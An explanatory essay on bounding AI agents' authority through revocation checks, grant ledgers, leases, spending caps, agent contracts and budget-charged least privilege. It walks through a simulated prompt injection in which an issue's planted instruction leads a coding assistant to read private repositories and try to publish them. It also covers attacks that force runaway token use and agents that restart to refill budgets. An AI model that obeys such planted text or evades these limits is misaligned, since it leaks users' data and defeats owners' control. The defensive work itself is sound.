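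No unauthorized change went through when the service did its own check, but this was guaranteed because the service and the scoring applied the same rule. The agents' behavior after a refusal is more informative. In a set of programming tasks, the owner silently revoked permission to publish to the live site, and the service then refused the publication. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to a separately approved test site in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. However, the instructions had named the test site as a fallback.

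Better models can't solve the whole problem, because sometimes the agent has no chance to check the current state before a change is carried out. LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, shows the model the current state when the model requests a change, waits for a person to approve, and then carries out the change without rechecking. In the study, all 28 writes that came up for approval after an owner's change were carried out without authority, because the model had no turn between the owner's change and the execution. In matched runs, a check added to the receiving service's path refused all 28.

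If one service records approvals and another makes the change, the two can't check and act in a single step. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for one exact action. Revoking the original approval doesn't cancel the reservation. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each clock is within ε of the true time, the change can happen up to τ + 2ε seconds after it is issued. With 16 parallel workers acting on separate targets, 95.5% of actions finished within 100 milliseconds and 99.95% within 300. A 300-millisecond delay in revocation matters little for most work, but by the same logic, a revocation can take an hour to take effect at a service that accepts one-hour tokens without checking back with the issuer.

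The evidence comes from the proposal's own author, and most of the tasks are synthetic. The method also depends on a complete policy, since the service can't check a fact the policy doesn't list.

### What the issuer has to remember

When agents can pass permissions to one another, the issuer needs a record of who granted what to whom, because a list of current permissions isn't enough to revoke one correctly. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two cases. In both, an organisation gives its manager agent the right to export data, and the manager passes that right to a second agent. In one case, the organisation also grants the right to the second agent directly. The list of current permissions is the same in both cases, since both agents may export. But when the organisation revokes the manager's right, the second agent keeps its access only if it also had the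 direct grant.

Choi and colleagues calculated how many bits a system needs to track one right among N agents. A system that never revokes anything needs about N bits, one for each agent. If grants are revocable, a system that keeps dormant grants on file needs about N² bits, one for each possible pair of giver and receiver. For 50 agents, that is about 2,500 bits instead of 50. Allowing each agent only one source for a right reduces the requirement, but then the second agent could not have kept the spare grant that preserved its access.

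A database can easily store 2,500 bits, but an agent that relies on its own summary of events can easily lose the ones that matter. Choi and colleagues built pairs of histories with the same current permissions and the same later revocation, but opposite correct answers. GPT-5.6 answered both halves correctly in 30 of 32 pairs when it had the full history, and in none when it had an automatic 256-token summary, because the summaries of the two histories were identical. When models kept their own notes in up to 1,024 tokens, Qwen3.6 got 57 of 96 pairs right and Gemma 4 got 61. With an exact record, they got 94 and 88. The record should therefore be kept in a ledger outside the agent, and the software that executes actions must treat it as binding. In a separate test, Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions under each of two arrangements. All eight went through when the ledger was only advisory,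 and none did when it could block them.

In the ledger that Choi and colleagues used, a grant that an agent passes on can't outlast the grant it came from. When the first grant expires, everything that depends on it has lapsed too, so nobody has to trace the chain. This makes the full record less critical, though it still matters for withdrawing a grant before it expires.

### Expiry dates that don't end access

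Many online services issue an access token that lasts about an hour and a refresh token, which software can exchange for a new access token without asking the user again. If the refresh token lasts 90 days and the agent stores both, the agent can obtain 2,160 hourly access tokens in a row, so its permission lasts 90 days rather than an hour. A thief who copies both tokens gets the same 90 days of access. Parkinson and colleagues' rule would prohibit this arrangement, because it requires any credential acquired under a lease to expire no later than the lease. Alternatively, the owner can keep the refresh token in a separate service that gives the agent only access tokens. The owner can then end the agent's access within the hour by stopping that service.

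Automatic renewal can have the same result. Gray and Cheriton noticed that if workstations renew their leases before they run out, an idle workstation keeps renewing leases for files that nobody is reading. Similarly, if a script renews an agent's 24-hour lease every night, the agent's permission never expires. The lease still limits how long revocation takes, because access stops within a day if the script fails or the owner turns it off, but it doesn't limit how long the agent holds the permission. To limit that, renewal has to depend on a decision, and it matters who may make it.

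The hardest case is a permission that expires on time, but after its effect has become permanent. Suppose the warehouse company had let the pipeline sign contracts on only one day in month 3, with the permission ending at midnight. The rental contract would still run for 36 months, with $140,000 of rent outstanding at the end of that month. Messages the agent has sent and data it has disclosed also persist after a permission expires. An expiry date limits what the agent can do next, so the decision to let it act has to account for permanent effects.

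### The warehouse on 30-day leases

Now suppose the warehouse company puts each of the pipeline's credentials on a 30-day lease, about one planning cycle, and renews only those needed for the coming month's work. By December the pipeline uses three credentials. Assume it never needs more than three at once during the year, including the new one it gains each month.

| End of month | Live credentials, no expiry | Live credentials, 30-day leases |
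|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 12 | 12 | 3 |

In December the pipeline has 3 live credentials instead of 12. Over the year, total access falls from 78 credential-months to 33, with 21 renewals. A thief who obtained the nine idle credentials in December could not use them. If the company had abandoned the warehouse in month 10, all the credentials would have lapsed within 30 days, even if nobody had remembered to revoke them.

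Other triggers could have ended some credentials sooner. For example, the login to the property-listing service could have closed in month 3, when the company rented its premises. The leases also create work because someone has to approve a lapsed credential, such as a carrier login that goes unused for two months, a second time if the pipeline needs it again.

The result depends on the company refusing to renew credentials the pipeline doesn't need. If it renewed everything, the pipeline would again hold 12 live credentials in December. Even with strict renewals, the remaining three might well include the freight account and write access to the inventory. Leases, like least privilege, therefore do little to limit authority that grows with the project's needs.

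## Caps on total spending and compute

A lease limits how long an agent may use something but not how much it may use in that time. A cumulative cap limits the total. The owner sets the cap, and software outside the agent keeps a ledger of what the agent has used and what it has reserved for actions still under way. A new action passes only if

used + reserved + cost of the new action ≤ cap.

As with the $150,000 cap considered earlier, the action's purpose makes no difference.

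### What the total covers

A limit per action restricts each purchase but not the number of purchases. For a cap on total spending, the owner has to choose a window, the period over which the cap counts before the count resets to zero, such as one month for the warehouse pipeline. A lifetime cap never resets unless the owner refills it.

| Limit | Most the pipeline could spend in 12 months | Effect at $8,000 a month |
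|---|---|---|
| $10,000 per purchase | No maximum | Never stops it |
| $10,000 per month | $120,000 | Never stops it |
| $90,000 over its lifetime | $90,000 | Stops it in month 12 |

By the end of month 11 the pipeline has spent $88,000. Another $8,000 would bring the total to $96,000, so the $90,000 lifetime cap blocks it. The monthly limit alone would permit $360,000 over three years.

The monthly limit also resets on the first of each month, so the pipeline could spend $10,000 on 31 January and another $10,000 the next day. A rolling window, which always counts spending over the previous 30 days, prevents this but still allows $10,000 every 30 days.

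A cap can limit what an agent holds at one time instead of what it spends over its lifetime. Unlike lifetime spending, holdings fall when the agent gives something up. With a cap of five credentials, the pipeline would reach the limit in month 5 and would have to give one up before taking a sixth. For compute, a holdings cap limits how many machines the agent rents at once. Renting ten machines for one day uses the same ten machine-days as renting one machine for ten days, but a holdings cap of four machines permits only the second. An agent that stays at four machines all year uses 1,460 machine-days without breaking the holdings cap, so an owner who cares about the total also needs a cap on machine-days.

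The $90,000 cap counts only payments, so it would not affect the rental contract until month 12, with 27 payments still to make. To count the contract when the pipeline signs it, the ledger has to record the contract's residual loss, which is what it would still cost after every available refund or cancellation.

### Runaway consumption

The warehouse pipeline accumulates over months, but much of the recent work on caps addresses a faster problem, in which an agent gets stuck and keeps calling a model. Providers bill for model use by the token, which here means a fragment of text a few characters long, not an access token. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) describe a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, running up a $47,000 bill. The system had no stopping condition, no budget and no live monitoring of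 costs. If the loop cost a steady $4,300 or so a day, a $500 daily limit would have cut the loss to about $5,500, and a $500 lifetime cap would have ended the loop within three hours.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of overruns from 2023 to 2026, taken from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. One user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending, and another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Khan found no case in which anything prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. Khan chose projects partly because they had such reports, so the catalogue shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

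Many agent frameworks limit the number of steps, which doesn't limit the cost of each step. Khan tested five common arrangements on a task that causes repeated retries, running each 30 times with a $0.02 cap. All five overspent in every run. Three limited only steps or turns, and the other two checked cost only after each call, too late to stop the call that crossed the cap. Khan's own tool checked before each call and never overspent. The runs used a setting that makes a model's output nearly the same each time, so 30 runs are little more evidence than one, but the results still show how each mechanism fails. In a related test with a cap of about half a cent, step limits allowed overshoots of up to 1,395% of the cap.

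### Reserve, then confirm or cancel

To refuse a call that would exceed the cap, the software must act before it knows the call's actual cost, so it reserves the most the call could cost. When the call ends, the software records the actual cost and releases the rest of the reservation. If the call was never sent, it cancels the reservation. For example, if agents A and B share a cap of $1,000 and have used $800, their outstanding reservations can total at most $200.

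| Event | Used | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $800 | $0 | $200 |
| A reserves up to $150 | $800 | $150 | $50 |
| B asks for $80 and is refused | $800 | $150 | $50 |
| A's action costs $90, which the ledger confirms | $890 | $0 | $110 |
| B asks again and reserves $80 | $890 | $80 | $30 |
| B's action never starts, so the ledger cancels the reservation | $890 | $0 | $110 |

*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents much as an operating system runs programs, includes both reservations and a simple advance check. The check rejects an operation that can't fit within the remaining budget, but it doesn't set money aside, so another agent can then use the same money. If an operation's outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, the system charges the full reservation. A bookkeeping failure can't undo an action that has already happened, so the reservation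 stays open until the system resolves it.

Nobody knows exactly what a model call costs until it ends. Ye and Tan regard this as a basic limit on enforcement, since their system can stop the next call but can't keep one expensive call from exceeding the budget. Khan instead calculates an upper bound on the cost from the length of the text sent and the longest reply the provider will allow. This works only if the provider enforces that maximum and reports usage accurately. Khan warns that the bound fails for reasoning models, because providers bill for the hidden text these models generate before answering and the maximum doesn't cover it. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own controls.

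Cautious estimates also leave money unused. Khan's default estimate reserved four to six times the actual cost. A company that runs 1,000 sessions a day at an average of $0.50 and pays its provider in advance would have to set aside about $3,000 a day to spend $500. In a test with a working agent framework and a $0.05 cap, the tool completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18. It spent $0.0404, leaving almost a fifth of the cap unused. All 40 would have cost about $0.073. Asking the provider for an exact count of the text sent brings the reservation close to the actual cost, but adds one to two seconds to each call.

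### Two agents, one item

Limiting each agent separately doesn't limit the task as a whole. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the purchase to two others, each with permission to buy one. Each obeys its limit, but together they buy two. A shared ledger prevents this if, once one agent reserves the single authorised purchase, the other has nothing left to reserve.

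The software must check the remaining amount and reserve it in one indivisible step. Otherwise two agents can both check the amount before either reserves it, and both will pass. Khan demonstrated the same fault with money. Three agents each made one model call at the same time under a small budget. Each call cost $0.00023, and the software estimated $0.00031. Khan ran each arrangement 30 times.

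| Arrangement | Budget | Calls made, of 3 | Units spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, separate check and charge | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared budget, indivisible check and reservation | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split equally in advance | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split equally in advance | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

When checking the budget and recording spending were separate steps, all three agents checked the budget before any of them had recorded its spending. Combining the two into one indivisible step let only one call through, because two reservations of 31 would have exceeded the budget of 60. Two calls would have cost 46, so the cautious estimate blocked a call the budget could have covered. Splitting the budget in advance gave each agent 20 units, too few for any call, but with a budget of 100 each agent had 33 and all three calls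 went through. A shared ledger uses a small budget better than fixed shares do, provided that checking and recording are a single indivisible step.

Khan's tool is written in Rust, a programming language that can stop a program from copying a value. An agent can therefore divide its budget but can't duplicate it, and a program that contains the sharing mistake won't compile. For a single agent, a four-line counter with the same cost estimates did just as well. So the tool mainly protects against programmers' mistakes with several agents, and Khan doesn't claim that it offers a stronger cap.

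### Retries and new names

When a purchase times out, the agent may not know whether it went through. A fixed key lets the seller recognise a repeated request, as with the $500 transfer described earlier, but Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead form a new plan. It might change the quantity, split the order or switch to another shop, and the new request would then lack the old key. The ledger should therefore tie the reservation to the purchase the user approved, whatever form the request takes, and keep it in place until someone finds out what happened. Revoking the approval blocks a second attempt but doesn't reveal whether the first one succeeded.

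If a 50,000-token cap is tied to an agent's name and the agent can restart under a new one, ten starts give it 500,000 tokens. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) attaches each budget to a subtask in a plan that the agent can't change during the run. Each subtask receives its ordinary budget only once, even if the agent restarts, replans or is renamed.

Repairs can also replenish a budget. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) study workflows in which a failed step can send work back to an earlier, finished step. A repair restores the attempts available to the steps it reruns. If each step has its own repair allowance, two steps can keep sending work back to each other forever because neither allowance ever runs out. They prove that a single allowance for the whole workflow, together with two other conditions, guarantees that the workflow ends. With R repairs,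 the workflow can make at most (R + 1) times the sum of the attempts allowed at each step. A workflow with five steps, three attempts per step and two repairs in total can therefore make at most 3 × 15 = 45 attempts. If no attempt can cost more than $2, the owner knows before approving the run that it will cost at most $90.

Such a calculation depends on software that enforces its numbers. When Bhardwaj and colleagues checked their own work, they found six cases where they had declared a limit in a readable place but never enforced it. Their system enforces the budget during attempts as well as between them, and reserves part of it so that an agent stopped at the limit can write an account of its progress.

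### Agent Contracts

Agent Contracts combine these limits with a description of the task. Ye and Tan define a contract as having seven parts:

- the inputs the agent receives;
- the outputs it must produce, with a minimum quality;
- the skills it may use, such as web search or running code;
- the resources it may consume, for example 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5;
- a start time and a maximum duration;
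- weighted success criteria and the score needed to pass;
- conditions that end the contract whether or not the task has succeeded.

A contract ends when any one of its resources runs out, even if others remain. A contract begins as a draft, becomes active, and ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated.

An agent can issue subcontracts to other agents, but the budgets it delegates may not add up to more than its own. Without this rule, an agent with 100,000 tokens could start ten helpers with 100,000 each and control a million. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% for coordination and unexpected costs. With 10% held back, three helpers with equal shares get 30,000 tokens each. If one finishes after using 18,000, the remaining 12,000 return to a common pool. The helpers may delegate in turn under the same rule. *Agent libOS* gets a similar result by charging each use in its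 ledger to the agent responsible and to every agent above it in the chain of delegation.

Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks and found that all could limit the number of iterations, and all supported token limits at least in part. None had a rule for dividing a budget among delegated agents.

The largest experiment used 70 programming problems, 31 easy and 39 of medium difficulty. One agent wrote code, and another tested it and either approved it or asked for changes. The pair attempted each problem twice. Under a contract, they had 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, and received updates on how much they had used. Without one, they had no token limit and up to six rounds.

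| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

Token use fell by 90% with the contract. The agents solved 37 of the 70 problems with it and 42 without it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but with so few problems, it is quite possible that the contract lowers the success rate by several percentage points. The variance in token use was 525 times lower with the contract. Without it, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, more than twice the average, so a few very long runs probably account for much of the reduction.

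The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the token cap, because the contract also halved the maximum number of rounds and the agents were told about their budget. Average use under the contract was only 7% of the 50,000 tokens allowed, which suggests that the cap itself seldom stopped a run.

In the second experiment, three agents worked in sequence on 50 research topics. The first gathered information, using at most six web searches, the second analysed it and the third wrote a report. They shared a budget of 100,000 tokens. Delegated budgets never exceeded their parent's, but this mainly confirms that the software works, since it checked the rule whenever it allocated a budget. In one run, the system halted an agent only after it had used 56,000 tokens, 40% over its limit of 40,000. If the shares had added up to the full 100,000 tokens and the other agents had used all of theirs, the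 total would have reached 116,000. Limiting delegated shares keeps the total within the parent's budget only if each agent also stays within its share.

Another test, on 50 logic puzzles, suggests that tight limits can reduce accuracy. With 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, the model solved 70% of the puzzles and ran out of time on 26%. With 90 seconds and moderate reasoning, it solved 86% and ran out of time on 10%. On 24 simulated crisis-communication tasks, by contrast, limits cut token use by 23% with no significant change in quality. One agent without limits kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it.

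### A budget that attackers cannot refill

An attacker can cause runaway consumption, for example by planting very long text in a web page or by returning false errors that make an agent retry. Chen and colleagues designed their system to limit the damage. A trusted program outside the agent controls the plan, the ledger and all access to models and tools. It reserves the maximum tokens for each call before sending it, records the actual use afterwards, and checks the result before passing it to the agent.

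The program sets each subtask's budget using earlier runs without attacks. It takes a high estimate of what the subtask needs, or the most tokens its first request could use if that is larger, and adds 2%. Each token under the overall cap always belongs to exactly one of five accounts: used, reserved for calls in progress, assigned to a subtask, not yet assigned, or set aside for recovery.

The recovery account holds 10% of the cap and covers at most three attempts per run to rescue interrupted subtasks. It is never refilled, because if failures brought in new budget, an attacker could get more by repeatedly causing them. An attacker can still drain the account but can't add to it.

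Chen and colleagues tested the design on 127 simulated tasks, most of them customer-service work for businesses such as airlines, shops and telephone companies. They compared it with an agent that followed the same plan and had a step limit and a deadline but no token budget. With the Qwen3.8-Flash model and no attacks, both versions succeeded on 76% of tasks and used almost the same number of tokens. The table shows the results for Qwen at the strongest level of each attack.

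| Attack | Tokens per task without budgets | Reduction with budgets | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text that stays in the agent's context | 274,700 | 22.5% | −14 points |
| Oversized tool output | 912,800 | 76.9% | −3 points |
| False timeout errors | 218,300 | 5.1% | +5 points |

The budgets helped most against oversized output and made little difference against false errors. Under planted text, they saved tokens but stopped the agent from finishing some tasks. Across all attack levels, turning off recovery reduced the success rate from 58% to 21% for planted text, from 64% to 23% for oversized output, and from 55% to 31% for false errors.

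The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit would have come from a single overall token cap, because neither version had only such a cap. The design also needs a plan whose subtasks the trusted program can define and verify in advance, so it suits airline bookings better than projects whose steps become clear only as the work proceeds.

### Layered limits in practice

Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance on agent costs, *Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, advises owners to set limits per cycle, per task and per day. A cycle here is one pass through an agent's reasoning loop, which is much shorter than a planning cycle. AWS says that software outside that loop should check these limits before each call, so that nobody can bypass them by manipulating the agent's prompt.

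Each limit catches a different fault. Suppose the limits are $0.50 per cycle, $20 per task and $300 per day. A single oversized call exceeds the cycle limit. An agent stuck in a loop at $0.40 per cycle stays under that limit but reaches the task limit after 50 cycles. If a fault starts hundreds of small tasks, each may stay under $20, but together they can reach the daily limit.

AWS also recommends slowing an agent down as it approaches its daily budget and cutting off only runaway sessions. It advises separate limits on tool calls and on the growth of an agent's memory. Each tool call incurs a charge for the service and another for the model to read the result. Text that stays in the agent's context adds to the cost of every later model call. AWS also recommends that owners approve changes that would raise costs substantially, such as adding an expensive tool.

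Model providers offer their own account-wide spending limits. Khan considers these stronger than anything a customer's software can enforce, because that software can't bypass them. But an account limit can't give each agent its own share or cover spending across several providers.

All three of AWS's layers apply to a single cycle, task or day, and none carries over to the next. A limit of $300 a day permits $109,500 a year, which is more than the warehouse pipeline's total spending of $96,000.

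## Charging for access while it is held

An agent's money runs out as it spends, but a database login still works after a thousand uses. A ledger of payments therefore doesn't record when the warehouse pipeline gains a credential. A cap on the number of credentials counts a login to a property-listing service the same as write access to the inventory. It also prevents a pipeline at its limit from getting an extra credential that it needs for only one afternoon.

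Alternatively, the owner can charge for authority by how long the agent holds it. Each credential has a charge per minute or per month, deducted from a budget that refills at a steady rate. If the budget runs out, the agent loses its extra access. Suppose the warehouse company charges one unit per credential per month. The pipeline's budget starts at 6 units and refills by 3 each month, up to a maximum of 6. As before, the pipeline gains one credential a month and gives none back.

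| Month | Credentials held | Charge | Budget at end of month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The budget runs out after six months. A pipeline that releases idle credentials and holds only three can continue indefinitely, even if it holds six in an occasional busy month. However, it can keep the same three credentials for years, including write access to the inventory.

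### Access budgets for people

Researchers first proposed charging for access as a way to control people. *MarketNet* (Yemini, Dailianas and colleagues, 2000) describes computer networks in which resources have prices and users have budgets, so an attacker's budget limits what the attacker can do.

JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, applied a similar idea to secret documents in 2004. The panel found the classification system so rigid that some military users avoided it. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), JASON wanted the government to decide how many secret documents it could tolerate losing in a year, and then share information up to that limit instead of trying to minimise risk. The limit has to be above zero because every operation carries some risk.

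JASON also wanted to price each transaction by its risk. The Washington Times (2004) reported that showing a document to a cleared person on a secure screen is less risky than handing over a paper copy, so it should cost less. The panel's unit was a token, equal to the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document on screen for one day. The price of access was its risk multiplied by the damage a leak would cause. Secrecy News pointed out that the panel did not analyse the obstacles to adopting such a system.

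JASON suggested handing tokens down through the hierarchy and granting them on request, and mentioned markets as a possibility without working out the details. In *Trading in Risk*, Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007) proposed that an organisation fix the total number of tokens and let employees trade them in an internal market. They acknowledged that nobody can measure risk accurately, that employees might hoard tokens or collude, and that a spy could have outside money. Their remedies include bonuses tied to the organisation's profits and higher access prices for anyone who stockpiles tokens. AI agents earn no bonuses, so that incentive doesn't apply to them, but an organisation can still fix the total number of tokens.

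Molloy and colleagues argue that the limit holds even if the risk estimates are wrong. The limit on the number of tokens does hold, but if the prices are too low, the same number of tokens can allow more harm than the organisation meant to accept. They had no real data on leaks, so they tested the market in simulations. There, fixed clearance levels produced more benefit than the market but far more harm.

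*Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) was motivated by hospitals, where staff sometimes urgently need a record that their role doesn't cover. It cites a study of eight Norwegian hospitals in which staff used an emergency override for 17% of all record accesses, too many for anyone to audit. In the paper's model, each employee has a budget for a period and pays for each task from it. Tasks outside the employee's role are allowed at a higher price. For example, an intern with a budget of 200 units a week pays 35 units instead of 7 for a task that belongs to someone else's role. If two roles must never be combined, the price is infinite.

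Salim and colleagues had not tried this on real staff, and they expected problems. Employees might save their budget and avoid records they need, or rush to spend what remains before it expires at the end of the period. A curious employee could infer from a high price which patient is famous. Administrators also have to price every task and estimate how often each employee will need it.

### Baseline, envelope and ceiling

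Salim and colleagues charge for each access, while elastic least privilege, which Parkinson and colleagues propose for AI agents, charges for holding it. It has three levels:

- the baseline, which the agent holds all the time at no charge;
- the envelope, which is the most the agent may hold without a change of policy by the owner;
- the ceiling, which forbids certain combinations of access at any price.

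The agent can lease anything between the baseline and the envelope. The issuer, the service that issues the agent's credentials, deducts the charges from a budget.

The main ceiling in the proposal follows a "rule of two" that Meta published in 2025. Under this rule, an agent may have any two of three properties: exposure to text from untrusted sources, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change things or send data outside. Having all three would let a stranger steal private data by planting instructions in text the agent reads. The issuer counts every property the session has had since it began, so an agent that has read untrusted text and private files can't become eligible to publish by giving up access to the files. A larger budget or approved extra credit doesn't permit a forbidden combination either.

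Other proposals also limit combinations. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* sets a maximum for each role and prohibits particular combinations. AWS's *Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends temporary credentials and boundaries that tighten when an agent handles sensitive data.

### What a grant costs

In elastic least privilege, the agent's access above the baseline costs this much per minute:

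cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each w is the power weight of one permission: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for the most powerful class of operation. The multiplier s equals 1/(1 − φ) and rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. A session with one of the three properties has φ = 1/3 and s = 1.5, and a session with two has φ = 2/3 and s = 3.

Because s applies to everything the agent has leased, a new permission can raise the charge for the others. Suppose an agent has read public comments, which are untrusted text, and is now reading code in a repository at a charge of 1.5 units a minute. If it also gets permission to write to the repository, it has two of the three properties, and the total charge becomes 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. Reading accounts for 3 of those units, twice its earlier charge. Apart from the surcharge for repeated requests, the charge depends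 only on what the agent holds and what the session has seen, so an agent that assembles a risky combination in small steps is charged no less for it than one that requests it all at once.

Each h is that surcharge. It starts at 1 and rises with every earlier request, including refused ones. In the paper's example, a request made a moment ago adds 0.25 to the next grant's h, one made 30 minutes ago adds 0.125, and one made an hour ago adds about 0.06. A burst of requests therefore raises the surcharge quickly. The surcharge doesn't depend on why the agent is asking, so it also rises when an agent keeps retrying because of temporary errors.

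The issuer grants a request only if the budget could cover the new total charge for ten minutes without any refill. Otherwise it asks the owner, who can approve a top-up that covers only the requested access. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline. An agent can't get a second budget by starting helpers, because helpers share its budget and the session's properties.

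The agent's planner also receives the prices, so it can compare tools before choosing one, track the charges for idle permissions, and return those permissions early.

### The build fix and the planted instruction

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the model with a short simulation of a coding assistant. They chose the numbers to make the model's behaviour visible and warn against treating the output as an empirical result. They have not built or tested a prototype.

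The assistant's user maintains a public repository, contributes to another and owns 48 private ones. At baseline, the assistant can read the issues that people post in the two public repositories. The budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. At minute 40, the user asks the assistant to fix a failing build in the first public repository.

| Minutes | Access above baseline | Cost per minute | Cost |
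|---|---|---|---|
| 40–46 | Read the code | 1.5 | 9 |
| 46–52 | Read and write the code | 14 | 84 |
| Total | | | 93 |

The second rate is 14 instead of 12 because the first request adds a surcharge to the second. If the assistant had requested both permissions at the start and held them for 20 minutes, it would have used 20 × 12 = 240 units. Most of the saving comes from releasing access on time. Requesting both at the start but releasing them at minute 52 would have used 12 × 12 = 144 units, so reading first saves another 51.

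The example assumes that the simulated planner responds to prices. A real planner might ignore them, or save budget by leaving the task unfinished. Parkinson and colleagues tested adding privilege notes to tools, but none of their five conditions enforced a budget, so the effect of a real charge on agents remains unknown.

At minute 90 the assistant starts summarising issues in the second public repository. One issue contains a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it, and the assistant follows it:

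1. From minute 92, it requests read access to one private repository a minute. It has now seen both untrusted text and private data, so s is 3. The surcharge raises the total cost from 3.5 units a minute after the first grant to 49.3 after the eighth.
2. At minute 96, it asks to open a pull request, a proposed code change that would be publicly visible, in the second public repository. This would complete the forbidden combination, so the ceiling refuses it.
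3. At minute 100, it asks for a ninth private repository. The new total would be about 59 units a minute, so the budget would need about 590 units, and it has about 450. The issuer asks the owner, and adds the next 21 requests to the same question. The owner sees one request for 22 private repositories during a task that only involves summarising issues.
4. Just after minute 110, the budget runs out and the issuer withdraws all eight permissions. Their leases had at least 42 minutes left.
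5. At minute 125, the assistant tries again to open a pull request. The ceiling refuses, because the session has still seen private code.

The ceiling stopped the theft. The budget held well over 500 units at minute 96, so the charge would not have prevented publication. The budget limited how much private code the assistant could read, and for how long. If the owner had approved all 22 repositories, the assistant could have read more code but could not have published it.

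### What the budget guarantees

Parkinson and colleagues derive a bound on the access an agent can lease over any period. In words, elevated authority summed over time can't exceed the opening budget, plus the refill, plus the top-ups the owner approves. As a formula,

∫ e(t) dt ≤ b₀ + r(t₁ − t₀) + Δ,

where the sum runs from time t₀ to time t₁. Here e(t) is the total weight of the leased permissions at time t, b₀ is the budget at the start, r is the refill per minute, and Δ is the total of the top-ups. The proof is short. The budget can't fall below zero, the refill adds at most r a minute, and the agent pays at least e(t) a minute because s and h are never less than 1.

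In the simulated attack, the assistant held its eight repositories for about 117 repository-minutes in total. From minute 92 until the budget ran out, the bound allowed about 690 repository-minutes. The multiplier and the surcharge account for the difference. They add no guarantee, since an agent that avoids both could use the full amount, but they make risky combinations and bursts use up the budget faster.

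The bound grows over time, so it doesn't limit an agent's lifetime total. At a refill rate of 5 units a minute, it is 600 + 5 × 1,440 = 7,800 units for the first day and grows by 7,200 each day after that. This refill is enough to hold five read permissions permanently, as long as the multiplier stays at 1. An owner who wants a fixed total has to set r to zero and decide when to refill.

The bound doesn't cover the baseline, which can grow. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that if an agent leases the same permission in a large enough share of its recent tasks, an audit should propose adding it to the baseline. The owner decides whether to add it. The audit also proposes removing baseline permissions the agent doesn't use. In the warehouse, the freight account would be a natural candidate for the baseline, and the agent would then no longer be charged for holding it. Parkinson and colleagues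 recognise that additions that each look reasonable can add up to too much access.

This assumes every action the agent can take passes through the issuer. The issuer also needs time to withdraw a permission, so the agent can exceed the bound by whatever it holds during that delay. GitHub already offers one-hour tokens for named repositories, but the proposal's 20-minute write lease would need either a way to revoke them sooner or an intermediary between the agent and GitHub.

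### Fast disclosures and lasting knowledge

A charge by the minute does little to deter an action that takes seconds. Suppose an agent works only from internal records, with no untrusted text. The rule of two then allows it both to read customer data and to send data outside. Holding one permission of each kind uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, so a ten-second upload uses 2 units out of 600. Even without instructions planted by an outsider, the agent could upload the wrong file by mistake or pursue an aim of its own.

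Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their bound limits exposure, not harm. They advise placing authority under the ceiling if its misuse can't be undone, or requiring approval for each use. Charging budget units for each item read would also help with bulk reading. In one of Salim and colleagues' examples, each patient record uses 2 units, so copying a table of 100 records uses 200 units however fast an employee does it. This doesn't help if a single document is enough to cause the damage.

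Information the agent keeps after its access ends is harder to charge for, because the charge stops when the agent gives up the permission. The ceiling partly makes up for this. In the simulation, it stopped the assistant from publishing at minute 125, about 15 minutes after the assistant had lost access to the private repositories. This protection ends with the session, so the issuer also has to treat any notes carried into the next session as sensitive. The ceiling will also permit the combination it is meant to prevent if someone wrongly labels a tool as unable to send data outside, and Parkinson and colleagues list reliable labelling as an open problem.

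Even correct labels don't limit how much an agent learns. The agent that upgraded a different system every week for 50 weeks would be charged for only one system at a time, so a refill large enough for one system would eventually cover access to all 50. Charging for each system or record the agent reads, from a budget that doesn't refill, would limit how much it could read in total. Releasing a permission would not refund that charge.

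### Arbitrary prices, drained budgets and blocked work

Parkinson and colleagues raise the objection that their weights are arbitrary, since nothing shows that writing is exactly three times as dangerous as reading. They reply that the order of the weights need not be arbitrary, and that their guarantees hold for any positive weights. This is right, but the weights determine how much access the guarantee allows. With a weight of 3, a budget of 600 units allows at most 200 minutes of write access, and with a weight of 30 it allows 20. They suggest setting the weights by replaying records of normal work and of attacks, so that normal tasks rarely require the owner to step in and attacks run out of budget early.

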